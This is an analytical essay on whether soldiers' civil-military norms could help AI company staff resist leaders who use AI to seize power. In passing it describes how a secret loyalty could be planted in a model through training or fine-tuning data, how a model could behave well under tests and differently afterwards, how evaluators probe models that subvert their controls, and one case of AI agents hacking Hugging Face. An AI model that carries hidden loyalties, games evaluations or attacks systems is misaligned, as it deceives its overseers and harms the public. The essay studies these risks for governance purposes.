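# Why Soldiers' Professional Norms May Not Transfer to AI Researchers

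## What are soldiers' professional norms, and why propose them for AI researchers?

Soldiers' professional norms are the standards that members of the armed forces hold themselves to in their dealings with the state, its leaders and the public. In established democracies, officers who follow these norms obey elected civilians, stay out of party politics and refuse to help anyone take power unlawfully. Scholars of civil-military relations have long counted this ethos among the reasons why such countries so rarely suffer coups. The norms have lately become relevant to frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some researchers fear that whoever controls such systems could use them to take over a country. If they are right, the people who build the systems might be in a position to stop their own leaders from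 seizing power, much as soldiers are now, and might need something like the soldiers' ethos.

### The officer as a professional

Discussions of soldiers' professional norms usually start with *The Soldier and the State*, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington published in 1957. It was the first attempt at a systematic theory of an old worry, which the later scholar Peter Feaver has described as a paradox. A society that fears others sets up an armed institution for protection, and then has to fear that the institution will turn on it. *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (Ashbrook Center, 2007) notes that this worry preoccupied the founders of the United States, and gives Huntington's important but flawed book "two cheers".

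Huntington argued that officers form a profession in the same sense as doctors, lawyers and the clergy. He said professions have three marks, which are expertise, responsibility and corporateness. Expertise is specialised knowledge that takes long study and practice to acquire. The officer's expertise is the management of violence, which means planning and directing armed force and is a different skill from firing a weapon. Responsibility means that the expert performs an essential service and owes the client or society some care in performing it. Corporateness is the members' sense of belonging to one body, apart from laypeople, that sets its own standards for entry and conduct and trains and disciplines its members. AI researchers clearly have the expertise. It is much less clear that they have a client beyond their employer, or any body that could discipline them.

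The US armed forces' handbook for officers (NDU Press, 2017) still uses the three marks, but treats Huntington's view that only officers are professionals as out of date. This change matters because an ethos meant to restrain a leader has to reach the people who would carry out the leader's orders as well as those who pass them on.

On the usual reading of Huntington, officers differ from other professionals because they have a single client, the state, whereas a doctor has many patients and a lawyer may drop one client and take up another. From this he derived a bargain he called objective control. Civilians let the officer corps run military affairs, and in return the corps keeps out of politics and serves "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state", as quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*. The corps has autonomy over operations and tactics, while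 civilians decide policy and grand strategy. On this account, civilian meddling in the military's sphere is self-defeating because it wears away the professionalism that keeps officers neutral.

### The four norms

Four norms either follow from this picture or have grown up around it:

- Loyalty to the constitution over any leader. American officers swear their oath to the Constitution, and the handbook from NDU Press treats oath and commission together as the basis of an ethic that all officers share.
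- Obedience to lawful civilian authority, including authority whose policies the officer thinks foolish.
- Nonpartisanship. Officers keep out of party politics and serve whichever party wins.
- Refusal of unlawful orders, which in clear cases is a legal duty as well as a moral one.

Soldiers' norms of obedience and political neutrality are good protection against a general who wants to rule, but less so against an elected leader who removes the checks on his own power one at a time, because he won the election and many of his orders will be lawful in form. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he calls this gradual kind of takeover an "executive coup" and distinguishes it from a military coup. He thinks mature democracies are robust against military coups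 and noticeably less so against executive ones. He cites Venezuela as a country that went from healthy democracy to authoritarian rule, and Hungary as a recent example of the slide.

Constitutional loyalty and refusal are the norms that matter most against an executive coup. Rudesill (2025), in *Executive Autocracy Versus Professional Ethics*, argues that autocracy inherently conflicts with the professional ethics of law, arms and intelligence. Autocracy requires complete subservience from everyone in the executive branch. The professional codes require heightened fidelity to the truth and forbid members to take part in wrongful conduct. They also require members to judge independently which courses of action are properly open to a principal, the person on whose behalf they act, and which are frivolous or illegal. Rudesill's argument is about what the codes demand, not how often professionals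 follow them under pressure. It also covers lawyers and intelligence officers, so soldiers are not the only possible model for an ethos that restrains those in power, though they are the most dramatic one.

### The insiders at an AI company

An insider here is someone whose job gives them access to a company's most capable AI systems or control over how the company builds them. Insiders include the researchers who design the training, the engineers who run it, the people who test the finished model, and the security staff who decide who gets access to what. Most of a company's lawyers, sales staff and office managers are not insiders, even senior ones.

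In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson lists three routes to a power grab: a military coup, "self-built hard power" (building one's own armed forces and economic might until one can overthrow the government), and the gradual removal of checks by an elected official. Powerful AI could help a leader on each of these routes, and so could the people who decide what the AI will and will not do.

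Secret loyalties are the case that bears most directly on insiders. An AI system with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. If a chief executive wanted the company's model to carry such a loyalty into the government and armed forces that buy it, somebody would have to put it there. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes several ways to do this, from planting text on the internet for the model to absorb in its initial training to adding examples or lines of code to the later fine-tuning that shapes its behaviour. Colleagues who review the code and test the model would then have to miss the loyalty or keep quiet about it, and it would have to survive into later generations of the model and into military systems. Davidson thinks there are few effective checks on chief executives in practice, but he also thinks that telling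 staff to keep quiet about a coup would backfire, because they live in the wider society and talk.

Other sources give different reasons why insiders matter. Brookings' *Researchers united* observes that power "does not deploy itself" and that AI's highly prized builders could organise, as workers at Amazon and Google sometimes have, to demand a say in how their employers test models and even a representative on the board. Transformer's news report *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that many potentially catastrophic risks could appear before a company releases a model, while only its own staff are using it, which makes whistleblowers vital to finding them.

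Insiders also have less influence after a sale. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, companies are poorly placed to police how governments use their systems, since much of the work is secret and contracts often require the company to retain no data. An engineer who would refuse to help with a coup may never learn that one is under way. So insiders can act as a restraint mostly while they are building the system and settling the terms of its use. Their influence may also be temporary, since AI could take over their work as well as that of soldiers.

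Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, meaning a power grab that uses advanced AI in place of the human supporters it would once have needed. He calls the figure "very made up" and reached it by assuming a couple of unlikely steps, each with a probability of roughly 40%. While explaining it, he wondered whether it should be higher, because a company and a head of state are separate routes to a coup. The estimate is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

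### The transfer argument

No author seems to have argued explicitly that AI staff should adopt soldiers' norms. The argument below is a reconstruction from work that treats soldiers' loyalty as a check on power and, separately, asks for a culture of vigilance at AI companies. Davidson does both in the AXRP interview but doesn't connect them. He worries about losing soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution, and his main remedy is to make military AI follow the law and answer to many people. He also asks company staff to be vigilant, but without appealing to the military.

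Set out in steps, the argument runs:

Premise 1 (restraint): In established democracies, soldiers' professional norms make it hard for a leader to seize power.

Premise 2 (likeness): Insiders at frontier AI companies are in a similar position to soldiers, because a leader who wanted to seize power with AI would need their help or at least their silence.

Premise 3 (teaching): Such norms can be taught to people who do not already hold them.

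Conclusion: AI staff should be given norms like those of soldiers.

The premise that professional norms restrain soldiers has some intuitive appeal. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and, just as important, expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so asking them to help with an executive coup would be "a really, really tall ask". He bases this on his impression of military culture and a passing reference to friction between Donald Trump and the military over protests, which falls short of proof.

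He does offer a mechanism, taken from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers in a coup want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another, so the plotters need to persuade everyone that the outcome is already settled. They capture the radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the senior generals support them, or they gather the top officers in one room, declare that everyone there has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Each officer may dislike the new regime and still submit, because he cannot tell what the others think and asking is dangerous. A widely known norm counters this because each officer knows in advance how the rest will behave.

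By the same mechanism, a minority can win if the majority does nothing. Davidson thinks a tenth of a force, loyal to the plotter, could be enough if the other nine-tenths defaulted to inaction. (He was discussing AI systems in the armed forces, but he had just applied the same logic to soldiers.) Officers who took nonpartisanship to mean sitting out a constitutional crisis would be that inactive majority. For the norms to restrain anyone, at least some people have to object where others can see.

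Soldiers and AI researchers resemble each other loosely, in that both control something powerful that a would-be autocrat cannot easily operate alone. But a soldier typically meets the problem as an order, which he can obey or refuse. An AI engineer may never receive an order, because a colleague on another team could slip a secret loyalty into the training data. That may be why Davidson advises staff to do much more than refuse. He wants them to decide beforehand what would make them blow the whistle, to seek positive confirmation that nobody is building in a hidden loyalty, and to treat such checks as routine even among colleagues who trust each other. He also argues that this makes commercial sense, because a government that knows secret loyalties are possible will want strong assurances before it puts a company's AI into critical systems.

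Several proposals already assume that an ethos for AI developers can be deliberately created, though nearly all of them look to medicine. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, wants to make AI engineering a profession and so move control over information and system design from companies to engineers, who could then prevent harm before a product exists. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath". The open letter in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* commits its signatories to the dignity of every human person and to technology that serves the common good. Sharma's proposal goes furthest because it would change who makes decisions. An oath or an open letter leaves the employer's authority unchanged, whereas a military officer's oath comes with a commission, which places him in an institution that can punish him.

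The medical model also addresses a somewhat different problem. A doctor's oath is mainly about harm to the patient, and its AI equivalents are mainly about harm from products, while the soldier's norms are about being used by one's superiors against the public, which is much closer to an AI-enabled coup. *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes a principle closer to the soldier's norms, that AI developers should seek as broad and legitimate authority for their decisions as circumstances allow. One reader who commented on it wanted to agree but objected that broad bases of authority are often "more confused" and tend towards the lowest common denominator. Officers in a settled democracy seldom face that difficulty, because elections and courts have already settled who holds legitimate authority.

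Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the norms would do more good than harm among AI researchers. Two possible harms come up in the AXRP interview. First, staff who feel responsible for stopping a coup might act on their own. Asked about employees who secretly alter a training run to block hidden loyalties, Davidson was nervous because the act is so similar to planting a loyalty, and he wanted both to be taboo. A norm of refusal borrowed from soldiers would have to keep the soldier's limits, which allow declining and reporting but not secret mutiny. Second, the norms could be too rigid. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal breakaway, and Davidson conceded that AI systems too strictly loyal to present law might lock in too much. People loyal to a constitution pose less of a problem, since they disagree about what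 it means and can change their minds.

The questions that remain bear on different steps of the argument:

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Do the norms hold soldiers back, or do the courts, legislatures and rival units around them? What became of soldiers' loyalty when they depended on a paymaster? |
| Likeness | Whom does an AI researcher serve? When must a soldier refuse, and what does the law offer an AI employee who refuses or reports? Does pay in company shares make refusal dearer? What did OpenAI's staff do in November 2023? Does the freedom to quit and protest make AI staff a better check than soldiers? Could a researcher recognise an illegitimate instruction? How many people would have to cooperate? |
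| Teaching | How does a recruit become an officer, and does AI research have an equivalent? |
| Conclusion | Which of the features that AI companies lack matter most? |

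## Do the norms restrain soldiers, or the checks around them?

The restraint premise is that soldiers' norms make it hard for a leader to seize power. It is difficult to test because countries whose officers hold these norms nearly always have independent courts, legislatures that control the military budget, and military police who will arrest a mutineer. Coups are rare in such countries, but the norms, the checks, or both could explain that. If the checks are the main reason, an AI company that copied only the norms would gain little.

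Scholars have offered several explanations of why soldiers hold back. Huntington and the sociologist Morris Janowitz attribute it to the kind of person an officer becomes, Peter Feaver to the risk of punishment, and Naunihal Singh to what soldiers expect other soldiers to do.

### Professionalism and integration

Huntington's bargain of autonomy in return for political neutrality rests on the claim that officers become professional because civilians leave them alone to develop their expertise, and that professional officers have no wish to rule. Huntington thought this arrangement would allow the United States to prevail in the Cold War. But as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* recounts, Feaver found that by many of Huntington's own indicators civilians never adopted it. The country prevailed anyway, and its generals did not try to take over. So officers can apparently stay obedient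 without the autonomy that was supposed to make them so, although their professionalism may still have helped.

Of the four, Huntington offers the most support for copying the ethos, since he sees it as the main restraint on soldiers. But he thought civilians had to control nonprofessional forces, such as civilian militias, directly and continuously, which he called subjective control. AI researchers have no body that admits or disciplines them, so in this respect they are closer to the militia than to the officer corps. Huntington's reasoning therefore implies that they should be under close outside supervision, at least until they become a profession.

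Janowitz distrusted the idea of an officer corps set apart. He wanted a politically sensitive profession, integrated with society and concerned with the measured use of force. According to one abstract in Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*, Janowitz's version is preferable for the years after the Vietnam War because it grew out of officers adapting to civilian control, while Huntington's grew out of their reaction against it. The abstract also warns against too much political sensitivity.

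Janowitz's view is that soldiers hold back because they share the values of the people they would have to suppress. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a case in Ghana that partly fits this view. Soldiers took power, discontent with their rule spread through society, and they eventually handed power back. Davidson attributes this to soldiers being part of the same society as everyone else. But these ties shortened the soldiers' rule without preventing the coup, so they may restrain soldiers more slowly than Janowitz's account requires.

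AI staff already live among civilians, so companies don't have to integrate them. But secrecy could cut them off, because people who cannot tell friends or colleagues what they are building lose much of the correction they would get from ordinary society. Janowitz's argument is therefore a better reason for companies to limit secret projects than to teach anyone military virtues.

Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, found neither model attractive after the Cold War and objected to their shared reliance on professionalism. The objection seems fair, because both men describe what a good officer is like but say less about what happens when an officer isn't like that.

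### Monitoring and punishment

Feaver bases his own answer, in *Armed Servants* (2003), on the economics of employment. Civilians are the principal and the military is their agent. The agent can either work, which means doing what civilians want in the way they want it, or shirk, which means following its own preferences. Feaver argues that the military's obedience depends on whether it expects civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour, and that civilians monitor less closely when monitoring is harder.

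The logic fits in one line if it includes a term for professional ethos. An agent complies when

G < p × C + D

where G is what the agent gains by disobeying, p is the chance that the principal catches and punishes the disobedience, C is the cost of the punishment to the agent, and D is the value the agent places on doing his duty. Feaver's emphasis falls on p and C. The norms that Huntington and Janowitz cared about enter through D.

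The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary. In every row the gain from disobeying is 10 and the punishment costs 20.

| Agent | Expected punishment (p × C) | Duty (D) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with strong ethos, weak monitoring | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 10 | 11 | Complies |
| Officer with weak ethos, strong monitoring | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 1 | 11 | Complies |
| Strong ethos, weak monitoring, in a coup with an 80% chance of success | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 | Complies, barely |
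| Weak ethos, strong monitoring, in the same coup | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 1 | 3 | Disobeys |
| AI employee with half the officer's ethos, weak monitoring | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 5 | 6 | Disobeys |

The rarity of coups is weak evidence that professional norms restrain soldiers. Outside a coup, a dutiful officer whom nobody watches behaves the same way as a cynical officer who obeys only because he is watched.

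The coup rows go beyond Feaver, who wrote mostly about smaller-scale defiance. They rest on the assumption that a plotter suffers punishment only if the coup fails, since otherwise the people who would have punished him are out of office. If the coup is likely to succeed, the threat of punishment loses most of its force, while the officer's sense of duty is as strong as before, so monitoring cannot fully replace the ethos. But even the dutiful officer in the table would give way if the winners were expected to punish those who had refused, and this lowered the payoff from refusing by 2.

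The last row shows the transfer argument without the checks, for an employee with half of an officer's sense of duty. A company may not be able to instil even that much. To keep this employee obedient, the chance of catching and punishing disobedience would have to rise from 5% to more than 25%.

Both parts of p × C are necessary. Feaver explained the friction between American civilians and officers in the 1990s partly in these terms. Civilians watched closely because monitoring seemed less burdensome than before, but officers expected less punishment and disagreed more with what civilians asked of them, so they shirked even while being watched. Punishment has been uneven in better-known cases. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two cases in which they see little doubt that officers were insubordinate: Douglas MacArthur's defiance of Harry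 Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell's part in blocking Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Clinton did not dismiss Powell. Both generals came out of the professional system that Huntington admired, so its norms evidently do not prevent a good deal of resistance short of a coup.

Unlike in Feaver's account of civilians and soldiers, the person who ultimately monitors an AI company's staff and can dismiss them is the one planning the power grab in this scenario, the chief executive. His monitoring makes it riskier for staff to refuse to help him. For the inequality to restrain him and his helpers, someone he does not control has to catch and punish them.

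### What soldiers expect of each other

Of the four, Singh offers the most systematic evidence about coups themselves. His *Seizing Power* (2014) combines an original dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, and case studies of Ghana's many coups and the 1991 attempt in the Soviet Union. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, where each player's best move depends on matching the others. He finds that success correlates strongly with the plotters' ability to project control and make victory look inevitable.

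The Soviet plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but formal command of the armed forces was not enough, and their attempt collapsed within days.

The strategic analyst Mitchell Sutton, in a review, rates the data highly and notes that the statistics allow for the rarity of the events. Still, a correlation between apparent control and success is partly to be expected, because a coup that is succeeding will also look successful. The interviews help here, since they record what participants and bystanders remember believing, though those memories may be self-serving. The more serious limit is that all 471 cases are attempts. They can show why some coups succeed and others fail, but they can't directly show why nobody attempts one in Canada or Denmark, which the restraint premise depends on.

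Davidson's summary of the book in the AXRP interview suggests that before a coup, soldiers may hate the government and still enforce its laws, because each expects the others to arrest him if he moves against it. The situation is stable because everyone's expectation makes everyone else's correct. A successful coup replaces it with another stable situation, in which everyone obeys the new ruler. Mutual expectation alone can therefore sustain a dictatorship as readily as a democracy. In an established democracy, widely known norms make soldiers more likely to expect each other to side with the constitution.

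If this is right, an ethos that each AI researcher held privately would restrain almost nobody. Researchers would have to know that their colleagues shared it, and that their colleagues knew this too. A public oath could therefore help even if it changed no one's character, and so could an anonymous staff survey if the company published the results. An outside monitor could help in the same way by announcing that something was wrong, because staff would know that their colleagues had heard it too.

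The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Norms plausibly restrain soldiers where other people are likely to catch and punish disobedience, and where soldiers know that their comrades share the norms. None of these works measures how much the norms contribute on their own. Feaver's logic suggests that they matter most during a coup, when the checks may be about to disappear.

### Evaluators inside the companies

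AI companies have recently begun to bring in outside monitors, mostly by choice. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's conditions for independence exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Its use of the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator fits poorly with the spirit of these conditions. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly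 and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and selected internal tests, and states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control, takes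 no payment, and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot that embeds six people at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its own access supports his argument.

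The evaluators' assignment limits their ability to restrain leaders more than their access does. Apollo's team will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. Both projects concern AI systems that act against their developer's wishes, but a model given a secret loyalty on the chief executive's orders would be acting as he wished. An evaluator with access to training data and code might find such a loyalty by chance, and a test for deception might detect a symptom of it, but nobody has asked these teams to investigate the company's leadership.

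Evaluators also cannot punish anyone. They can publish their findings, which may lose a company customers or goodwill. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives its complete findings. In Feaver's terms, the schemes modestly raise the chance of catching misconduct but leave punishment mostly to others. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

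Monitors depend on insiders who will talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will hear less, whoever is right about the firings. Even when employees do talk, Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

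### The accord, the audits and the courts

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes its main commitments as monitoring what AI systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and working with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its word risks little beyond embarrassment. It also gives the government no inspectors of its own, so officials see only what the companies and their chosen auditors decide to show them.

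California and New York already require safety disclosures and incident reports. Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, becoming the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

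The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require companies to give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company may, however, require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies. It sends the state a redacted report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

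The audit covers whether the company meets the act's requirements, chiefly that it write and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. A power grab by insiders is not on the list. Davidson points out that many coups kill nobody, and a system carrying out a plotter's instructions is under human supervision of a kind. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and much of an executive coup would take that form.

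A more relevant clause requires the company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. An auditor checking this might catch an engineer who had planted a secret loyalty in a model without approval. But a change that the chief executive had approved would presumably count as authorised.

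Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the audits cover, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. A fine of that size seems unlikely to deter anyone who expected to gain control of the country.

A state court's order can bind an AI lab much more tightly than an evaluator's report. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack that its AI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI has replied that he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI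 to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the state has to learn of the conduct before it can sue, and in this case the companies involved had disclosed the attack themselves.

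## How does a recruit become an officer, and does AI research have an equivalent?

The transfer argument assumes that people who do not already hold soldiers' norms can learn them. The US armed forces are good evidence that this is possible, because they turn thousands of civilians into officers every year. But the process takes a long time and relies on institutions that AI companies do not have.

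### The making of an officer

There are three main routes to becoming an officer. West Point and the other service academies combine a four-year degree with military training. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps trains students at civilian universities alongside their studies. Officer candidate schools train college graduates and serving enlisted soldiers for a few months. At the end of each route, the new officer swears the oath to the Constitution and receives a commission, the president's formal grant of an officer's authority.

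An academy graduate owes five years of active duty. Officers return to school throughout their careers, taking a course in their own branch soon after commissioning, another as captains, a staff college course at around ten years and, if they are among the minority selected, a war college course later. Under a system known as "up or out", boards of more senior officers choose whom to promote, typically to major after about ten years and to colonel after about 22, and officers passed over twice generally have to leave. A full career lasts 20 to 30 years, partly because the pension rules reward those who reach 20.

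Officers are also subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a separate criminal code that Congress enacted in 1950. It criminalizes conduct that would only get a civilian fired, such as disobeying a superior's lawful order.

| Step | Likely effect on loyalty | Who can take the status away |
|---|---|---|
| Academy or officer training | Cadets learn the norms beside their future colleagues. West Point's honor code forbids them to tolerate cheating as well as to cheat. | The academy or training command |
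| Commission | Everyone swears publicly to the same constitution. | In peacetime only a court-martial can dismiss an officer, though the services can also discharge one after an administrative hearing. |
| Repeated schooling | Officers go over the norms again at each level and make friends outside their own unit. | The service, which rarely promotes an officer who fails |
| Promotion | An officer's future depends on the profession's judgement more than on one boss, though this can also reward conformity. | Promotion boards, the president and, from major upwards, the Senate |
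| Military justice | Breaking the rules can mean prison. | Courts-martial, with appeals that can reach a court of civilian judges |

No single person controls all five steps. A president can remove a general from a post, but he can't quickly replace the officer corps, because nearly all colonels start as lieutenants (doctors and lawyers are among the exceptions). A leader who wanted more pliable colonels would have to choose them from officers the old system had trained.

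The table lists plausible effects, but nobody seems to have measured them individually. The steps also don't work on everyone. Douglas MacArthur graduated from West Point and later ran it, but he still defied Truman.

### What AI research lacks

AI research has no equivalent of any of these steps. Anyone can call themselves an AI researcher. The field has no licence, no common curriculum and no body that can strike a researcher off a register. Researchers come from computer science, physics, mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy, and some arrive without a degree.

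Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why this matters by comparing AI development with medicine. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argues that the principles work in medicine because of four features that AI development lacks:

- Common aims and fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to put someone else's interests first. Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health, whereas AI developers work for companies that answer to shareholders.
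- Professional history and norms. Medicine has rewritten its standards after its worst failures, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from fields with different histories and cultures and have no such shared record.
- Proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and a stock of precedents. A developer who has promised "fairness" has to work out alone what it requires.
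- Legal and professional accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise. The main professional bodies in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, can only expel a member, who can then carry on working.

Officers have the four things that Mittelstadt says medicine has and AI development lacks. They serve one constitution, inherit a long military tradition, train with detailed rules and can go to prison for breaking them. So his comparison would come out much the same with soldiers in place of doctors.

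Mittelstadt's paper is seven years old, and the accountability gap has since narrowed for companies. Laws such as the Illinois act impose duties on developers of large models, but they define a developer as a firm, and none of them can bar an engineer from working. Mittelstadt might not mind this much, since he warned that codes for individuals draw attention to unethical people and away from unethical organisations, and that employers will always constrain what developers can do. This is a good objection to relying on staff ethos in ordinary cases, such as a biased product, but a weaker one when the head of the organisation is leading a power grab.

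### Licensing AI developers

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with tools such as facial recognition for the police. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai make a fuller case in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021). In their example, a developer finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make it perform worse. She tells her managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace her. Society would be better off if every developer in her position refused to continue, but a developer who refuses alone loses her job and the company ships the tool anyway. Strümke and her colleagues call this a social dilemma, and say the example generalises from developers who have asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs.

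Their remedy is to make AI development a single profession. Anyone working on medium- or high-risk systems would need a licence, national bodies would keep registers and write the code of conduct, and a developer who broke the code could lose the licence. The licence would protect a developer who refused an order to break the code, because the employer would know that any replacement was bound by the same code. The risk of losing it would also discourage developers from complying. The protection for those who refuse depends on what people expect of one another, as in Singh's account of coups.

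Strümke and colleagues concede that the benefits are uncertain and that it is hard to define who counts as an AI developer. Their mechanism works best when an employer needs nearly everyone to go along, but a power grab may need only a few people. If 500 licensed people could plant a secret loyalty and only 1% were willing, the plotter would still have five to choose from. He would also keep the work hidden, so the licensing body might never have a case to hear. In an executive coup, the plotter may already control the government that oversees the licensing body, so the body's independence would matter as much as its code.

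The employer may not need a licensed human. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, drawing on a report by the Anthropic Institute, says that by August 2026 AI agents in Anthropic's research organisations were working about 19 hours for every hour worked by a person. If an agent will do what a licensed engineer refuses to do, licensing people does not prevent the work, although somebody still has to instruct the agent.

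A licence would probably help most in more common cases like the hiring tool, where the employer wants something harmful, is fairly open about it and cares about the law. Against a secret plot, it would mainly help as a public oath would, by showing researchers that their colleagues had accepted the same rules.

### Does a code change decisions?

A profession's code matters only if it changes what members do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the ACM code changes decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that its culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link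 to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, on topics such as user data and honesty to customers, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen "Dieselgate" scandal, in which cars ran software that cut their emissions only when it detected an official test. Forty-two of the 105 professionals said they would build such software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who had not. This is worrying because a model with a secret loyalty would also have to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

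None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate when asked about news stories chose to build the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to notorious cases may work better than a code of ethics. That seems plausible, though students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

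McNamara's null result is good evidence against relying on a published code alone, but very weak evidence against anything like officer training. Participants spent a few minutes with a document, while a cadet spends four years among people who enforce the norms on one another. The experiment also recorded only what people said they would do, and with about 50 professionals in each group it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 27 percentage points on a single question. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that similarly found no discernible effect on unethical behaviour from the mere existence of a code, but did find an effect where organisations built codes into their culture and enforced them. No later experiment seems to have repeated McNamara's test on staff at frontier AI companies, where it would be most useful.

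### How long AI staff stay

A military-style ethos takes years to form, and many AI staff do not stay that long. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company because its AI staff have no separate profile. All four figures are approximate, since people write their own LinkedIn profiles. If recruits kept leaving at the same rate, about 57% of Anthropic's and 37% of OpenAI's would remain after five years, when an academy graduate can first leave.

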